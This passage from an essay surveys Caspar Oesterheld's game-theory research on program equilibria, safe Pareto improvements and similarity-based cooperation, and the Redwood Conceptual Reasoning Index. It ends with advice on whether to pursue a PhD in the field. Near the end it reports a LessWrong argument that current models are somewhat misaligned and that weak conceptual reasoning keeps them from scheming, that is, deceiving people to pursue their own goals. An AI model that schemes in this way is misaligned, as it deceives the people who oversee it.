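The theorem fails without shared randomness, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate defects by trying to steal the gold, he gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. One lawyer is not enough to stop him. Suppose a pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent has a 3/4 chance of seeing the program defect in simulation, but because the opponents use different random numbers, both see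 it only 9/16 of the time. The deviating pirate gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 otherwise. His overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. Having the others punish him by defecting themselves does not help enough either.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely purely on simulation cannot recover the full folk theorem without shared randomness. The theorem does hold for these programs, even without shared randomness, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move, as in the game of taking $1 or giving $3. Exactly which equilibria are possible in other games is still an open question.

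Although the theorem doesn't show it, the positive result with shared randomness requires some of the coordination that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Everyone has to use the same list and the same ε to get the intended outcome. Oesterheld conceded on AXRP that the original program needed no such agreement. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond neatly to repeated games.

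### Too many equilibria

Game theorists often welcome folk theorems because they show that cooperation can be stable, but Oesterheld told AXRP that he had "very mixed feelings" about them. In the game above, lopsided outcomes like the one in the previous section can also be stable. A player who always cooperates may tolerate an opponent who cooperates only 60% of the time, because the alternative is mutual defection. In other games, a player's opponents can do far more harm, and almost any outcome slightly better than the worst they can inflict can be an equilibrium. Filan added that having more equilibria makes players less likely to coordinate on one.

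Equilibrium selection is harder when programs can read each other. Oesterheld has tried two approaches to this problem. Safe Pareto improvements improve the possible outcomes without solving the selection problem. Similarity-based cooperation gives the programs less information about each other.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for a setting in which people have representatives play a game for them and tell the representatives what to value. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that leaves each of these people at least as well off, however the representatives would have played without the change.

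On AXRP, Oesterheld gave the example of two countries disputing a territory. Each has a commission that decides whether to send troops, and if both send them, there is a war. The countries could jointly tell their commissions to send a person with a flag instead, and to treat a clash of two flags as being as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same problem as before, so they should decide it the same way. A country that would have taken the territory unopposed still takes it, but a war is replaced by two people with flags meeting. The countries can agree to this without predicting which outcome the commissions would have reached.

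The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. The countries also need to make their commitments conditional on each other's, which they could do with programs that read each other's code.

Vojta Kovařík objected that the scheme may change how the delegates bargain. If a country knows that clashes will be harmless, it has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission, and the other country can foresee this and refuse to take part. Oesterheld accepted that this rules the method out in some cases, but thought it could still work where the default is visible, for example if a company uses the same AI system for all its negotiations, including those where no such scheme is possible. The objection seems serious for all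 schemes of this kind, since anyone sophisticated enough to adopt one can also anticipate the problem.

Filan worried that the parties would have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. If two flags go up, for example, the countries could split the territory or one of them could get it all. Oesterheld replied that if war is worse for both than losing the territory, a country can let the other choose and still be better off than if they had fought. This argument is persuasive for wars, but less so for disputes where a breakdown does little harm.

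The original scheme also requires each side to verify what the other's delegate has been told to value, which is hopeless if the delegate is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses promises that others can check afterwards. In its example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They agree to write down their choices first, and each pair of written choices determines a lottery over what they actually do. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", their payoffs are 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. If both write "announcement", each gets 3.2 instead of 2. If both write "navy", they face a lottery between war and joint control instead of certain war. The gains come partly from letting one country claim the whole seaway, which neither would dare do without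 the other's consent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, extend the idea to an outsider who chooses which game others will play. They call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and study what one can infer without solving it. Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete under arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond, so nobody knows an efficient general method, but there is an efficient method under the most natural assumptions. This work turns a philosophical difficulty into a question about algorithms, which a computer science department can assess.

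The latest extension, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), lets players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or deal with an outside bettor. A game of Chicken illustrates the use of an outside bettor. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The payoffs therefore total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The players agree to make their choices on paper only, always play an outcome worth 6 in total, and make payments so that each ends up with what the paper choices would have given them. If both wrote "dare", 24 is left over and goes to whoever holds a security that the players sold beforehand.

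In the equilibrium where each player dares with probability 1/6, the security pays out one time in 36 and is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Each player receives half the price whatever happens, and their incentives stay the same. The scheme works in almost any game where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, provided somebody will buy the security and the sale does not affect how the players act.

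Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common and larger, but tended to make it harder to agree on one, which gives some experimental support to Filan's worry about bargaining.

### Similarity-based cooperation

In a 2023 paper with Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Conitzer and Jakob Foerster, Oesterheld considered players whose programs receive only a single number, which measures how different they are from each other. A program might cooperate if the number is below some threshold and otherwise defect. If any measure of difference is allowed, the full folk theorem holds again, including outcomes worse than every ordinary Nash equilibrium. But in symmetric games, under fairly strong conditions on the measure, any equilibrium that no other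 equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, so giving the programs less information can produce a better set of equilibria.

The similarity has to concern how the programs play this game. Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP that two programs could share 99% of their code and differ only in the 1% that determines whether they cooperate. Full cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the similarity measurement has noise spread evenly between zero and any upper limit, however large. But if the noise averages zero, even a slight amount makes threshold programs defect at least half the time for some payoffs.

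The experiments used neural networks in a game where even cooperating required computing a complicated function. The researchers repeatedly trained each network in turn to do well against the other, a method called alternating best response. When the networks started out random, this led to mutual defection, because a network benefits from rewarding similarity only if its opponent already does so, and a random opponent does not.

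The researchers therefore added a pre-training stage. Each network learned to do well against randomly generated opponents and against an exact copy of itself, with both copies adjusted at once. The resulting networks cooperated with similar opponents and defected more as the difference grew. Networks that were pre-trained separately and then paired cooperated almost fully at first. Alternating best-response training then reduced their cooperation somewhat before it levelled off.

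Oesterheld did not have a complete explanation. One likely cause is that the pre-trained networks cooperated about as much at a small difference as at none, so an opponent could defect a little and still receive about as much cooperation. Once both networks have become less cooperative, neither has an incentive to cooperate more again. LOLA, a more sophisticated method in which each learner considers how its moves affect what the other learns, did not work reliably either. The experiments show that fairly crude training can find a partly cooperative equilibrium and stay there, but not that networks would find one unaided, since the pre-training directly rewards cooperation with copies.

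### Is game theory the right home?

Filan made several complaints about game theory in the 2023 interview. He said that, according to Daniel Ellsberg, the United States had made little use of it in planning for nuclear war. He also said that it doesn't obviously predict behaviour well, that many games have several equilibria, that Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and that the theory has no satisfactory way to represent communication.

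Oesterheld thought many game theorists would agree with much of this. On computation, he said real players probably do something in the spirit of Nash equilibrium without getting it exactly right, but describing what they actually do would be much harder. He also conceded that game theory "doesn't really have a model for this 'talking it out' thing", even where talking seems an easy way to reach a good outcome. Filan said he had never seen a convincing analysis of bargaining.

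Moving from people to AI systems helps with only some of these problems. Oesterheld suggested that the rational agent model may fit advanced AI better than it fits humans, and that AI systems can make more credible commitments. But such commitments often also add equilibria. His work on safe Pareto improvements responds directly to that problem, but none of these papers offers a general theory of how agents reach agreement through discussion.

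Game theorists have shown limited interest in transparent programs. Oesterheld said on AXRP in 2026 that most of them find the setting weird because humans can't read each other's source code. Filan was surprised, given how much trading and bidding for advertisements computers already do. Oesterheld replied that trading firms have good reasons to keep their programs secret, and that in auctions usually only the auctioneer's rules are public, a one-sided transparency that game theorists have long studied. He thought governments were a closer match, since they have constitutions and public policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists, but this had not interested game theorists either.

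Safe Pareto improvements had also received little follow-up by May 2025, when Sauerberg and Oesterheld could cite only one published work on them besides the original paper. In that work, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé design programs that renegotiate when their default moves would lead to a wasteful outcome.

A game theorist who visited the simulation paper's poster at AAAI made a more specific criticism. He found it strange that the paper claimed robustness without defining it as a solution concept, a formal criterion like Nash equilibrium for which outcomes count as solutions. Oesterheld agreed that "robust program equilibrium" is only an intuitive idea, even though it is the title of his 2019 paper. The newer paper does define a class of programs that respond to what other programs do and ignore how they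 are written, so a stray space in an opponent's code makes no difference. But this doesn't settle how a program should treat an opponent that behaves slightly differently, say by cooperating 95% of the time. Oesterheld expected the answer to depend on the game, which may be why nobody has formally defined robustness.

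## What the degree led to, and whether AI can now do this research

### Where the papers appeared

Game theorists showed limited interest in transparent programs, but Oesterheld had little trouble publishing in computer science. The site rankdblp, which sorts papers by venue, lists 19 papers he published at main conferences between 2020 and 2026. The table also includes his two papers in philosophy journals from the same years.

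| Venue | Papers | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NeurIPS (large AI conferences) | 12 | programs that simulate each other, similarity-based cooperation, players who forget, learning in Newcomb-like environments |
| AAMAS and UAI (specialised AI conferences) | 3 | safe Pareto improvements, honest predictions |
| WINE (economics and computation) | 2 | rewarding experts for advice |
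| TARK (rationality and knowledge) | 2 | bounded inductive rationality, choosing which game others play |
| *Synthese* and *The Philosophical Quarterly* | 2 | agents that seek an overseer's approval, the Dutch book against CDT |

The large conferences mostly took his questions once they had become questions about learning or computation. Conitzer had written about Sleeping Beauty as a philosopher in 2015. Eight years later he, Oesterheld and Emanuel Tewolde were among the authors of "The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games", one of two IJCAI papers on the subject in ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar*. Imperfect recall means that a player forgets something it once knew, as Sleeping Beauty does. Newcomb's problem got into NeurIPS as a paper on reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper on whether a CDT agent should suspect that it is a simulation stayed closer to philosophy,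 and CSAuthors, another bibliography, lists it only as a preprint. (These databases can miss philosophy journals. Both omit the *Philosophical Quarterly* paper.)

Oesterheld is listed first on only one of the 12 papers at large conferences, the one on similarity-based cooperation, but on six of the seven at smaller conferences. Author order is a rough guide because a few of the papers list authors alphabetically, but it suggests that he published work on his own questions mainly at smaller conferences and reached the largest ones through joint work. A student who wants a conventional machine learning career should probably plan to do a lot of joint work.

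### From Carnegie Mellon to Redwood

Oesterheld's doctorate took more than seven years. He started in 2018, when Conitzer was still at Duke, and did not finish before February 2026. His MATS profile now lists the degree as completed, but neither the profile nor the bibliographies give a thesis title or completion date.

By August 2026 he was at Redwood Research, working with Emery Cooper, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner on how well AI models reason about philosophical questions. Cooper was first author of the paper on simulation-based programs. The research on philosophical reasoning began as a side project during his doctorate. In December 2024 Oesterheld announced a set of questions for testing language models on Newcomb-like problems on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He had written them with Cooper, Nguyen and others, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A first collection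 of rated philosophical arguments followed in November 2025.

MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for prospective research fellows, gives his reasons. It predicts that soon "most important work will be done by AI", including work on AI safety, how to organise society, and acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other, like the distant civilisations in his 2017 paper. AI companies already have a strong incentive to improve coding, so the Redwood team wants to improve useful skills that ordinary training is likely to neglect. Oesterheld has gone from working on such questions himself to preparing AI systems to work on them.

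### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team calls the neglected skill conceptual reasoning. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a conceptual question as one where nobody can realistically check the answer and no method for settling it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by arguing. Examples include whether humans have free will and which equilibrium is good or fair when a game has several, a question Oesterheld had worked around for years. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is one of the team's standard examples of a question that is not conceptual.

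In August 2026 the team and two Anthropic researchers published an index of how well models do this (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The index combines three benchmarks. LMCA, which tests how well models judge arguments, counts for 60%. ACCoRD, a test of consistency, and DTBench, a test of decision theory, count for 20% each.

LMCA avoids the problem of unknown answers by focusing on arguments instead of conclusions. Nobody can show that utilitarianism is true or false, but people on both sides can often agree that a given objection to it is serious. The dataset has 560 short texts that take a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Raters give each argument an overall score and also score, among other things, how central its target is to the position, how strongly it undermines that target and whether it is correct.

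One text in the 2025 version contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and would be true even if she were wrong. The three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because anyone who calls all her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. That critique got between 0.95 and 1.

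A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The experts do not fully agree with each other. To measure their agreement, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. From this, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

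Still, the standard is largely one person's judgement. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and colleagues rated some of them again. The human raters agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them, but philosophers from a different circle might rate differently. In the 2025 version, a model could also have done fairly well by recognising the style of a critique, because those written by models were disproportionately weak and long ones by the team were almost always strong.

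ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers fit together. For example, researchers ask one instance of a model how probable claim A is and another how probable it is that A and B are both true. The second probability must not be higher. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the team checked by hand. Inconsistent answers are good evidence of poor reasoning, but a model can also be consistently wrong, so passing the test is much weaker evidence of good reasoning.

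DTBench draws directly on Oesterheld's doctoral subject. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or interact with near copies of themselves. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority, and Cooper checked every answer. The index counts 407 of the questions. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no objectively correct answers, according to Epoch AI.

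A model that reached the estimated ceiling on all three benchmarks would have an index score of 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). As of 10 August 2026, the highest score was 73.6 ± 2.1, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the index even though it did better than Anthropic's other models on many outside tests, so the index does not simply measure general ability. But Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, missing about eight. Random guessing would get 40%.

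Most of the remaining gap is therefore in judging arguments and staying consistent. The gap may close soon, because scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. The newest models may already score higher than those tested in August.

People disagree about whether to speed this up. In a LessWrong post, *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming (deceiving people to pursue their own goals). Supporters of the work accept that it could make scheming more likely, but expect it to help safety research more. The steady rise in scores complicates both positions. If companies' ordinary training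 improves conceptual reasoning anyway, Redwood has less to add, but the weakness that williawa wants to preserve is also disappearing without Redwood's help.

### The 2023 answer, three years later

Filan objected in 2023 that an aligned AI could do this research. Oesterheld conceded this for well-specified technical problems but doubted it for conceptual ones. Filan added on AXRP that the objection depends only on the weak premise that AI could solve these problems as well as people could if they tried.

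For technical problems, AI has gone well beyond that. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another that made it fully proportional by using random choices. Whether an algorithm could run in proportional time without randomness had been an open question for decades.

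The three researchers credit OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model with all the main ideas, produced "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson (2026) reports this in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* and adds that his wife Dana had spent about two years on the problem. His post also covers AI proofs, from Anthropic and from OpenAI, of a central conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since the 1970s, and mentions Anthropic's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Redwood team had used the original Riemann hypothesis as an example of a non-conceptual question 14 months earlier.

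Oesterheld's own example, a faster algorithm for three-player games, is the same kind of task, so he was right to concede it. The concession now applies to much of his published work, including how hard it is to tell whether one game is a safe improvement on another, and which payoffs programs can sustain if they simulate each other without shared randomness. Such questions are mathematics once somebody has stated them exactly, and a model like 6.2 Astra could probably answer many of them. Results like these also did a lot to get his subjects into computer science conferences.

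But it is much harder to say whether AI can come up with the question in the first place. The spanning tree problem had been fully specified for decades. Nobody had asked how to compute a safe Pareto improvement before Oesterheld and Conitzer defined one, and they had to decide what should count as "safe" when nobody can predict how the delegates will play.

The 98% on DTBench shows that models can follow the reasoning in Newcomb-like problems, which is a real achievement in a subject where people easily get confused. The questions are about Oesterheld's own speciality, and he wrote most of them, but the score doesn't settle whether AI can do his research. Each question comes with a list of possible answers, one of which Oesterheld and Cooper already knew to be right, and the index leaves out the questions on which decision theorists disagree. A model might work out that a CDT agent would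 buy one of the seller's boxes in the 2021 paper without being able to come up with the seller, which was the paper's contribution.

LMCA is closer to research, because philosophers spend much of their time judging objections. However, the index measures only how well models judge arguments supplied to them. The team also has a method for testing how well models produce arguments, which it hopes to add to the index later. One model writes a new objection, and a second model rates it after seeing rated examples. But writing a good objection to an existing text is a smaller achievement than developing a new theory.

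The 2025 experiments gave some support to Oesterheld's distinction between technical and conceptual problems. Reasoning at length before answering helps models greatly in mathematics, but it hardly changed how well they ranked critiques. With the extra reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over. However, the later rise in index scores suggests that the gap between the two kinds of problem is not permanent.

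There is little evidence about original philosophical work by AI. In *AI for Philosophy*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Strohmaier (2026) writes that journals are receiving significant numbers of AI-generated papers "of dubious quality", although he expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research eventually. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a system he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments and look for objections, and it keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them. It can also check formalised arguments by computer. Their working prototype so far deals only with philosophical questions about AI research.

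The case for Oesterheld's doubt about conceptual problems has weakened since 2023, but nothing here refutes it. A model that judges arguments nearly as well as the experts would already help someone write a paper on decision theory.

### Whether to spend the years now

The main argument against starting such a PhD is how long it takes. A student who began in autumn 2027 and took as long as Oesterheld would finish in late 2034 at the earliest. If the team's forecast is right, models will by then have been near the limit of what LMCA can measure for about seven years. Even a four- or five-year PhD would end in the 2030s. Oesterheld's view that AI will soon do most of the important work also counts against a long PhD, at least for someone whose main aim is to influence how AI develops.

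Oesterheld's MATS stream is a quicker way into this research than a PhD. Fellows get one or two hours of individual mentoring a week, and most of them build datasets or test ways of training models to reason better. They can contribute to his current research without first repeating his earlier work. But the work is mostly on AI models, and only a small minority of fellows are expected to suit projects on how AI systems reason about decision theory and acausal interactions, so the stream is a poor substitute for someone who wants to work on Newcomb's problem itself.

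The case for the doctorate is that somebody still has to judge the answers. Although a computer can check a proof about spanning trees, no program can certify that a definition of fairness is right. LMCA depends on many hours of work by people whose judgement others have reason to trust. Rating a short argument took 5 to 15 minutes on average, so the 2,140 ratings must have taken roughly 180 to 535 hours, before any discussion. The team mentions Oesterheld's publications on decision theory when it vouches for DTBench. He could write hundreds of original questions with reliable answers because he had spent years on the subject, and a few months of mentoring would hardly have been enough.

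A doctorate also lets a student change direction, as Oesterheld did when he started testing language models in 2024. Anyone starting now should use that freedom early and be wary of a thesis that consists mainly of complexity proofs, even though such papers have been easier to get into large conferences. It would be safer to build the thesis around new definitions and the arguments for them, and to let AI do much of the proving.

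For most people who are undecided, doing a fellowship first seems better. It takes far less time than a PhD and would show them whether they like this kind of work. They could still apply for a PhD afterwards, with a better idea of which parts of the research AI still can't do.
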